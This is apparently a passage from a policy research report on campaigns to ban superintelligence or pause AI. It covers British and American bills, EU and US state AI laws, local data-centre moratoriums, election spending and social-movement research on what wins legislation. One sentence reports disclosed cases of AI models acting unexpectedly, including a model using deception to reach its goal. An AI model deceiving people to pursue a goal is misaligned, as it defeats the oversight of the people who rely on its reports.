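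The rules on recklessness could apply well beyond projects that aim at superintelligence. If a company's work significantly improved its models' hacking skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could help develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or failed to consider it properly, and that a reasonable developer would have stopped. A cautious company might well stop improving general-purpose models in Britain, so the draft could work much like a moratorium. Much would depend on the precautions the home secretary later prescribed.

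The home secretary could also inspect premises, test AI systems and order a company to suspend an activity. If a model's capabilities came close to threatening national security, an emergency order could halt work for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rules.

None of this applies to work carried out wholly abroad. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would have to change what it does there, but the law would not cover a model that an American company trained in Texas. The draft would therefore require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban, though other governments could refuse, and to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject twice a year.

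The draft would also need correcting before anyone could enforce it. Its penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

### Sobel's bill in the queue

Sobel had worked with ControlAI before. In March 2026 he tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that PauseAI UK was also trying to amend. Sobel's amendment would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

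On 8 September Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he told the Commons a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the same day that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

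Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change his mind. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's 125 signatures, because it asked Burnham to back a specific bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

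The Commons was due to hold the bill's second reading, its first full debate, on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but not Sobel's. His bill is also missing from the 28 that UK Parliament lists for 4 December. MPs often postpone a bill that has no chance of being debated that day, so its absence doesn't mean that Sobel had given up.

Very few bills of this kind become law. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays in each session for private members' bills, about 65 hours in total, according to the Hansard Society's *Why are Private Members' Bills debated on a Friday?* (2022). Bills whose sponsors won a place in an annual ballot go first and usually take up the time. A bill further down can advance only if nobody objects when the clerk reads out its title at the end of the day. In 2025, MPs called out "Object" to Zero Hour's Climate and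 Nature Bill, and the debate moved to the following May, according to Westminster Brief. Thirteen of the 22 bills listed for 13 November belonged to the Conservative MP for Christchurch.

The government could find time for Sobel's bill if it wanted to. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed instead to a planned "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government wanted to lead the world on AI rules but could not agree how far they should go. ControlAI's best chance of a statute is probably to get part of its draft into a government bill, as Sobel tried to do in March.

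MPs returned to the subject in November. On the 18th, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report, *Guardrails for growth*. Select committees can only make recommendations, and the government normally replies within two months. On the 19th, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, one of ControlAI's signatories, was due to lead a debate calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and restrictions on superintelligence. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first debate on the subject in the main Commons chamber. In December 2025, with PauseAI's help, MPs had debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room.

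### The American ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Because it includes a pause, the American bill is closer to what PauseAI wants than ControlAI's draft is.

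The bill came from the left of American politics. Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Casar is a progressive Democrat. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) treats the bill as their faction's project, and Food & Water Watch is collecting signatures for it. Its origins on the left put it at a disadvantage in a Republican Congress. Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to make progress because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. More cosponsors would not necessarily have helped, as Citizens' Climate Lobby found with its carbon fee.

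Republicans' own AI bills did no better. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed an "AI Emergency Button Act" and asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Josh Hawley of Missouri had a separate safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. At the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

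When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill and seek sponsors again. They would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who is in office until January 2029. Casar already seems to be looking for an easier bill to pass. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that his priority for the next Congress is a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. ControlAI's British draft includes a similar ban in its rules on precursors. A narrower bill might attract a few Republicans, but companies that rely on AI for their own research would have good reason to fight it.

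Sanders still supports the broader version. He again called for both a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

### Who got the bills introduced?

ControlAI's role in the British bill is unusually well documented. Its staff wrote the text and said beforehand that lawmakers who supported their campaign would introduce it. Sobel had signed their statement and tabled their amendment. He may well have taken up AI in some form anyway, but this bill probably would not exist without ControlAI. Its staff also supported Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, who thanked them in January 2026 when he opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

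Briefing alone has persuaded a few dozen lawmakers to sign a letter, a dozen to sponsor an amendment and one to introduce a bill, although PauseAI's leaders argue that it does not move lawmakers. But none of these lawmakers had to defy a party whip or take the blame for closing a laboratory, and the government could refuse them all without any obvious consequence. There is no sign that PauseAI UK or any other chapter contributed to the bill.

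In the United States, the sponsors' own politics seem to have mattered more. ControlAI had little more than one full-time employee there, though it said in September that it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The American bill's "precursor" traits resemble the British draft's precursor skills, which suggests the drafters had talked or read each other's work. Sanders also had an electoral purpose. Six weeks before the midterm elections, he told Wu that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". Irreplaceable's walkout came a month after the bill appeared, so it cannot have prompted the bill.

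Events also helped advance both bills. In the weeks before Sobel's speech, financial regulators in several countries warned about frontier AI, after AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed cases of models acting unexpectedly, including one that used deception to reach its goal. By the time Sanders and Casar announced their ban, some people in industry and government were also calling for a pause on the most advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). ControlAI can't take credit for those warnings, but it had a finished draft when they came.

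## AI and data-centre laws already passed, and who won them

The bills to ban superintelligence have not advanced, but several legislatures have passed other laws on AI. Governments wrote most of the national ones, and small policy groups helped write California's. None of these laws halts the training of more powerful models. Residents of American towns and counties have won hundreds of binding restrictions on building data centres. Many of these are moratoriums, but they apply to the buildings, not the models that companies train inside them.

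### Governments wrote the national laws

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before PauseAI's first protest. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so the Act needed votes in the European Parliament and among national governments, but not in national parliaments. The Commission's draft focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and barely covered general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbied in Brussels with a small staff and no chapters, was among the groups that wanted the Act to cover these models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most of the legislators wanted this too.

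In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose AI models with voluntary codes. Two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had lobbied against the rules. A lighter version survived, and the EU passed the Act in 2024. If a model takes more than 10^25 calculations to train, its developer must normally assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but companies do not need permission to train a model.

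Other countries' laws ask less of developers:

| Law | Who wrote it | What it requires of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (passed 2024, in force January 2026) | A parliamentary committee, which merged 19 bills | Safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of compute; fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) | The government | Cooperation with government policy, with no penalties |
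| Italy's Law 132 (2025) | The government | Little beyond the EU Act, though it makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime |
| Vietnam's AI Law (passed 2025, in force March 2026) | The government | Duties that increase with the level of risk |

Officials can evidently pass AI laws without a mass movement behind them, though in Europe they did face organised pressure from across the continent. European Digital Rights, a network of national digital rights groups, campaigned on the AI Act for years with dozens of allies, mostly about surveillance and discrimination. The final text bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as this coalition wanted, but lacks the full ban on facial recognition in public places that it also sought. The coalition did not ask for a halt to AI development. South Korean civil society groups had less success, and complained that their country's Act did too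 little for people harmed by AI systems.

These laws are weak evidence about whether a movement could win a moratorium, because governments had their own reasons to want them. The Japanese and South Korean acts promote the AI industry as well as regulate it, and the EU wanted one set of rules for its single market. Government support can also weaken, as in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses after companies complained about the burden.

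### State laws and their sponsors

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it helped write the text and find votes. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had three sponsors in 2024. Two of them, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and Economic Security California Action, worked through small policy staffs. The third, Encode Justice, had student chapters and a founder who started it in high school. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also urged the governor to sign the bill.

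SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice.

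A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which followed much of that advice. Its sponsors were Encode (which had shortened its name), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, another small policy group. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It left out the earlier bill's requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and undergo audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

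New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and Encode campaigned for it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it that December. The final text dropped the bar on release, borrowed heavily from California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect in January 2027.

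Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had earlier dropped such a requirement.

Encode sponsored both Californian bills, and Newsom signed only the weaker one, so the bills' content seems to have mattered more than who backed them. Encode's student chapters gave reporters and legislators a sympathetic group of young people to meet. But the organisation's most visible work on these bills was drafting, testimony and negotiation, which professional staff could have done without any chapters.

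### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal statute could override all these state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget bill that repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act. State attorneys general and governors from both parties objected, as did child-safety groups, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but one that President Trump signed that December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them.

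In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed barring states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, which quotes the wording. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

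Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The talks stalled at the end of that month, and Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December, so the state laws stand.

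Campaigners for a moratorium may find the Senate's trade harder to refuse than the earlier ones. A federal power to block unsafe models would be much closer to what they want than anything California or New York has passed. But if Congress gave that power to an administration that did not want to use it, states would lose their own laws and get little in exchange.

### Hundreds of local pauses

Town boards have no authority over how companies train AI, but they can refuse to process applications for new buildings, and boards across the United States have done this to data centres. *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory of local pauses, shows adoptions accelerating in 2025 and rising steeply in early 2026. The law firm Perkins Coie calls these pauses regulatory "time-outs" in *The Rack Report* (2026). Most last six to twelve months and are meant to give officials time to write permanent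 rules.

Counts of local data-centre restrictions vary widely. S&P Global cites a Bipartisan Policy Center report from late July 2026 that found 54 local moratoriums. Two weeks later, Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres. In October, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) put the number of towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban at nearly 500. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a zoning rule that restricts data centres is not a moratorium. At least a few hundred local governments have almost certainly acted. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that cities and counties in California passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or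 bans between June and October.

The residents behind these measures mostly complain about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, air pollution and the loss of land. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* cites a Gallup poll from May in which nearly three-quarters of Americans, including more than 60 per cent of Republicans, opposed building data centres in their area.

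Besides public meetings, local groups have used petitions to force a public vote and recall elections against officials who supported data centres, according to a National League of Cities tracker described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Some cities have negotiated instead, including St Louis, which obtained about $15 million in community benefits in return for a proposed project. Money could not resolve objections based on the risk of extinction, as it can with complaints about water pipes or noisy cooling systems.

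The campaigns work partly because a county can usually decide what gets built on its land. The town meetings that voted for a nuclear freeze had no such power over missiles, nor did Devonport's council over warships. Companies also find local politics awkward. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, points out that they would have to lobby hundreds of separate governments, in places where opponents have a better chance of influencing the process.

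### New York's pause

In May 2026 more than 350 residents of Lysander, a town near Syracuse, attended their town board's monthly meeting to oppose a proposed 300-megawatt data centre on a 120-acre site. The board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Environmental groups were asking for a similar moratorium statewide. Food & Water Watch, which also supports the American superintelligence ban, had proposed one lasting three years.

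In June New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. It would stop permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts for a year, create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres and require a public hearing before any future permit. Governor Hochul was running for re-election and had said that municipalities should decide the matter. On 14 July, instead of signing the bill, she issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a pause of this kind.

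The order is much narrower than the bill, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It covers only data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more and need certain state environmental permits. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or some kinds of research. Projects with complete applications on 14 July can go ahead, and so can any that need only local approval. The pause lasts until officials finish a statewide environmental review. Hochul said this would take up to a year, but the order sets no deadline.

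The order's stated purpose is to keep ordinary customers from paying for the power lines and other upgrades that data centres need. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. Hochul also mentioned noise, land and water, but did not give safety from advanced AI as a reason.

Supporters of the bill kept pressing Hochul to sign it. The New York Public Interest Research Group, a nonprofit, told Inside Climate News that the order was "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents". About 200 people rallied for the bill in Lansing, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). After Hochul won re-election in November, NY Renews' *Gov Hochul* (2026) asked supporters to send her a letter congratulating her and urging her to sign. Campaigners rallied again on 2 December, when the bill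 had still not reached her desk, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

There is good reason to think the campaign changed policy. Hochul had left the question to towns, but she paused permits herself about five weeks after legislators passed their bill and less than four months before an election. Her executive order binds state officials, but a governor can withdraw it without asking the legislature. Maine's campaigners got less. Their legislature approved a moratorium in April, before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

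Organised labour was divided. The president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said that New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs". Unions whose members build data centres would presumably object to a halt to frontier AI for the same reason.

### What a building pause leaves alone

Despite their number, the local moratoriums have delayed little construction. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, checked projects one by one and found only three likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three total about 2.3 gigawatts, out of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Most pauses covered the wrong site or permit, or would end before they could affect the project. These figures leave out a pause by Texas's environmental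 regulator, and they cannot include data centres that companies decided not to propose.

Geography limits what local bans can do. Tilton (2026) found in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are heading for rural ones. Developers can also avoid a ban by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker rules, so the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends that states step in. Even a state may be too small, since the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

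Local governments can also lack the legal power to act. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to impose a pause after hearing doubts about their authority, according to Perkins Coie. States can take away the power that local governments do have, and Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* reports that some have begun to override local preferences.

A pause on building data centres would not restrict AI training, even if every county adopted one. Zoning law governs what people may build on a piece of land, and environmental permits govern a facility's effects on air and water, but neither lets officials decide which software runs inside. A company could train its next model in an existing data centre or in another country, and it could move chips to training from other work. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more from the same amount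 of compute.

A long pause on building data centres across most of the country would probably slow frontier AI, because the largest training runs need ever more chips and power. But it would also block data centres that have nothing to do with frontier models. The pauses that towns have adopted will end when officials finish their rules on noise, water and power. Companies that meet those rules can then build data centres and train any model they like in them.

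### What donors and voters did in 2026

The AI industry tried to influence legislation through elections as well as lobbying. Its main election group was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The group launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

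Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October 2026 the committee had spent only $28.4 million and had reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Hashim and Irwin's newsletter had helped stir up that backlash, so they were not neutral, but the spending figures come from official filings.

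Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry spent heavily without getting a winner who opposed regulation. The spending could still have been worthwhile if it made other state legislators afraid to write similar bills. Much of the committee's later spending went to races that were not close, where a victory would be weak evidence of its influence.

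Groups that favour AI safety rules were also spending. In October, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Wiener, who wrote California's two bills. Another group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. These groups raise money from donors and do not need chapters. They also mostly want AI regulation, which is much weaker than a moratorium.

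Voters' clearest decisions about AI in 2026 concerned data centres. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. The Miami Herald's *Map Shows Where Data Center Bans Could Strike Next* reports that 86 per cent voted for a ban in Monterey Park, California. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centres a week after the November election, although no company had applied to build one there.

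Somebody who votes to keep a data centre out of town may still be happy to use AI that runs in the next county, much as people in Colrain voted for both the nuclear freeze and Reagan. These votes are therefore easy to misread as opposition to AI itself, but they do show campaigners where many people are already angry at AI companies.

### Pittsburgh's small coalition

Few local groups have tried to use that mood to press Congress on AI's most serious risks. One is the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which a volunteer started in February 2026 and runs in two to six hours a week. Its members include the League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union. The founder had expected to need at least 15 organisations before a congressional office would take the coalition seriously, but a handful was enough to get a meeting.

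The coalition asks its representatives to work towards an international treaty on frontier AI and to introduce a resolution supporting one. It has an ongoing relationship with the staff of one House member. After a widely reported AI incident, it sent the office news coverage and analysis, which led to a longer meeting with the aide who handles AI. That aide covers many other subjects and was glad of the help. ControlAI's staff do much of the same work, but the coalition does it at almost no cost and has the advantage that its visitors live in the district.

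The first aide the founder met was already worried about the risks and had been urging the congressman to take them more seriously. The congressman kept replying that he needed to see that the issue was a top priority for his constituents. This supports PauseAI's theory about legislators better than its imaginary member of the European Parliament does, but the account covers only one office and comes from someone who wants others to copy the method. The congressman had made no public statement on the subject by the time the founder described the work, and a coalition with a few member organisations cannot yet show him that many of his voters care.

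## Whether structure explains which campaigns won

If structure decided which campaigns won, campaigns with the same structure should have had similar results. The table compares the main cases. "Cost" means what the government would have had to give up or impose on others.

| Campaign or law | Who set the demand | Who pressed legislators | Did a governing party adopt it? | Cost | Binding national law | Durability |
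|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear freeze | One researcher, whose text local groups took up | Local groups and Washington lobbyists | No | Very high | None | – |
| US weapons-test limits, 1985 and 1992 | Members of Congress and expert groups | Lobbyists, scientists and some local groups | No | Low, since Moscow had stopped its own tests | Budget clauses | The 1985 ban needed regular renewal; tests did not resume after the nine-month halt of 1992 |
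| New Zealand's nuclear-free zone | Peace campaigners | Local groups, through councils | Yes | Low | 1987 Act | Still in force |
| Landmine ban | Six founding organisations | National coalitions | Yes, in the countries that joined | Low | Statutes in about 75 countries | Five countries left in 2025–26 |
| Nuclear weapons ban treaty | ICAN and friendly governments | National partner organisations | Only in countries without the weapons | Almost none for members | Statutes in some member states | Untested |
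| Big Ask, Britain | National staff | Staff and local groups | Yes | Low at first | 2008 Act | In force, but the Conservatives promise repeal |
| Big Ask, Finland | National group | Mostly volunteers | Yes | Low at first | 2015 Act | A stronger Act followed in 2022 |
| Big Ask, Hungary | National group | National group and regional partners | Yes, until industry objected | High for industry | None until a weak Act in 2020 | – |
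| US cap and trade | Companies and large environmental groups | Professional lobbyists | Yes | High | None | – |
| Citizens' Climate Lobby | National staff | Chapters | No | High | None | – |
| Inflation Reduction Act | Movement groups pushed the idea; insiders wrote the text | Insiders, with help from Sunrise's hubs | Yes | High for the treasury, low for industry | 2022 Act | Congress repealed many main provisions in 2025 |
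| PauseAI | Central team | Chapters | No | Very high | None | – |
| ControlAI | Central staff | Central staff | No | Very high | None | – |

Structure is a poor explanation of which campaigns won. The American nuclear freeze campaign and the New Zealand peace movement were both loose networks of local groups, but only the New Zealand movement got its law. Friends of the Earth's Finnish and Hungarian groups belonged to the same federation and both demanded a climate law. Finland passed one in 2015, while the Hungarian bill lapsed in 2010.

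A governing party's support came closest to being a requirement for winning. Nearly every binding law in the table followed it. The exception is the American test limits, which Congress imposed on reluctant presidents by attaching them to spending bills. Few parliaments outside the United States are that independent of the government. But a governing party's support was not enough by itself, as Hungary and the American cap-and-trade bill show.

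Low cost looks almost as reliable a predictor of success, but the Inflation Reduction Act passed despite being enormously expensive. Most of the money went to companies and households, so the cost to the treasury is probably the wrong measure. Legislators seem to worry more about who will lose something and how loudly those people will complain.

Campaigns with local groups won in New Zealand, Britain and Finland, but the freeze, Citizens' Climate Lobby and PauseAI have also used local groups and have not won. Only two campaigns in the table relied solely on central staff or professional lobbyists, and neither has won a national law. However, in a smaller case outside the table, a single veterans' organisation with a good relationship with one senator helped to get a moratorium on American landmine exports in 1992.

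Laws passed with support from several parties have mostly lasted longer than those one party forced through. But broad agreement can also form in favour of repeal, as when Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the landmine treaty with no votes against.

These are well-known campaigns, and they differ from one another in many ways at once. Any pattern among so few could be an accident.

### Gamson's 53 protest groups

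The sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid this problem with a larger sample. *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) followed 53 American groups that challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. Gamson picked them at random from hundreds, according to Fuller. Of the 53 groups, 49 per cent won most or all of the new advantages they sought.

*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reports that the successful groups in Gamson's study tended to be centralised, bureaucratic and free of internal splits. By "bureaucratic" Gamson meant having written rules, a list of members and several levels of organisation. The loosely organised freeze campaign would have scored badly. Groups with a single demand also did better than groups with several.

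Kretschmer notes that Gamson's centralised groups were the best at avoiding splits, while groups with a flat structure were far more likely to split. In a centralised group, someone can settle a quarrel before members leave.

Gamson published the full data, and other sociologists soon criticised the analysis. Giugni (1994) collects their objections in *The outcomes of social movements*. Gamson had mostly compared two traits at a time, which cannot show whether centralisation helps or merely accompanies something else that does. Trade unions made up a large part of the sample. One group's success may also have depended on another's, so the 53 cases may not have been independent.

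Several researchers then reanalysed the same groups with better statistics:

| Reanalysis | What went with success |
|---|---|
| Steedly and Foley, 1979 | Not trying to displace opponents, having many allies, avoiding splits, limited goals, willingness to use sanctions |
| Goldstone, 1980 | National crises; organisation and tactics had no effect |
| Mirowsky and Ross, 1981 | The group's beliefs and goals above all, then its organisation |
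| Frey and colleagues, 1992 | Not trying to displace opponents, avoiding splits |

Goldstone's result is the strongest evidence against the idea that structure matters. It started a long argument with Gamson, largely about method. The other three partly support Gamson, most strongly on the value of avoiding splits. Centralisation may therefore help mainly by keeping a group together, and a federation with firm rules might also stay together.

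*The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. That finding is less welcome for campaigners against superintelligence, because a ban would end the project that several AI companies were founded to pursue, even though it would leave the companies in existence.

This evidence all comes from one country before 1946, and "new advantages" could mean a wage rise as easily as a law. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward offered a respectable opposing view, arguing that poor people's movements win through disruption and that building a strong organisation wastes the moment when they could win most.

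### Central agendas and foreign allies

Wong's theory, in which the centre sets the agenda and local units carry it out, fits the mixed evidence better than a plain preference for centralisation. According to Quarter (2014), Wong also thinks this division of labour matters more than a group's funding. Wong's article *A time for change?* adds the example of the Arms Trade Treaty, whose campaigners lacked a common agenda for years until the Control Arms coalition gave them one.

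Wong's theory explains national statutes less well. The British Big Ask and Citizens' Climate Lobby were both organised much as Wong recommends. The Big Ask won, but neither chamber of Congress has voted on Citizens' Climate Lobby's carbon fee. New Zealand's campaigners had no central body that could enforce anything, yet they got one of the strongest laws in the table. A common message may be enough to change a government's policy, which Wong counted as success, but passing a statute also requires a majority willing to vote for it.

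Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink offered a different account of international campaigns in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They asked what happens when a government refuses to listen to its own citizens. In what they called the boomerang pattern:

1. Local activists find that their government ignores or represses them.
2. They send information to allies abroad.
3. The allies press their own governments or an international body.
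4. Those governments or bodies press the first government from outside.

Keck and Sikkink's cases included Argentina under military rule in the 1970s, when exiles and human rights groups helped persuade the United States to cut military aid. They argued that the method works best when the target needs something from outsiders, such as aid or a good reputation. They also argued that it helps if the harm is easy to understand, with a short chain of causes from the culprit to an injured person.

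Foreign pressure has a weak record in these campaigns. Five governments left the landmine treaty despite the campaign's international appeals. Washington pressed New Zealand to act against the campaign's aims there, and also failed. The best candidate for a boomerang is the American halt to nuclear tests. Wittner claims that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev, whose halt to Soviet tests then made the American one easier.

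Foreign allies have been more useful as a source of ideas than as a way to force governments to act. Finnish and Irish campaigners could point to an existing British law. An example like this helps less than forcing a government to act would, and it requires a first country to pass a law without much help.

### Do calls and emails change votes?

Chapters are worth building only if legislators behave differently when constituents contact them. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole tested this in Michigan in 2011, during a real campaign for a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. According to *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015), they randomly chose which legislators would get calls. A consulting firm then phoned those legislators' constituents, described the bill and connected anyone willing to help directly to the legislator's office.

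Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those who got none. Across all 148 members of Michigan's legislature, an effect of that size would add about 17 votes, enough to decide many close votes. But the experiment included so few legislators that the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator and found no detectable difference between them. The effect also did not vary with the legislator's party or the competitiveness of the district. If this holds elsewhere, a campaign should put a few callers in every district before it recruits hundreds in one. The result also gives some support to Skocpol's emphasis on having members spread widely.

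In an earlier experiment, Bergan randomised an email campaign aimed at New Hampshire legislators. Bergan called the effect on legislators "substantial" in the conclusion, which Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reproduces. Bergan suspected that phone calls might work even better, because more personal contact also works better in get-out-the-vote drives.

Both experiments took place in state legislatures. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that recommends contacting legislators, concedes that federal ones represent many more people and get more mail. A more serious limitation is that the anti-bullying bill got little press coverage and the parties had no fixed positions on it. Bergan expects contact to matter less on prominent, polarised subjects. Superintelligence arguably drew little attention until recently, but it is becoming more prominent, with bills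 in two countries and a national walkout.

The Brexit debate is one example of constituents contacting their MPs about a highly prominent issue. In the summer of 2019, the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum, had 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed one. It emailed a random four-fifths of them and asked them to write to their MP. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, found that 3.4 per cent of those emailed did so, compared with 0.1 per cent of those who got no email.

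That produced an extra 3,344 messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each, at almost no cost. The campaign thought it needed only seven more MPs. The experiment did not measure votes, however, and Parliament never approved a second referendum. Ten messages would probably not move an MP who had already taken a public side on such a major issue.

### Protests and Belgian politicians

PauseAI's leaders, Da Rui and Fournes, base their case for marches and letters partly on the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians respond to movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested that idea in an experiment with 269 Belgian politicians, including 251 members of parliament and 12 ministers.

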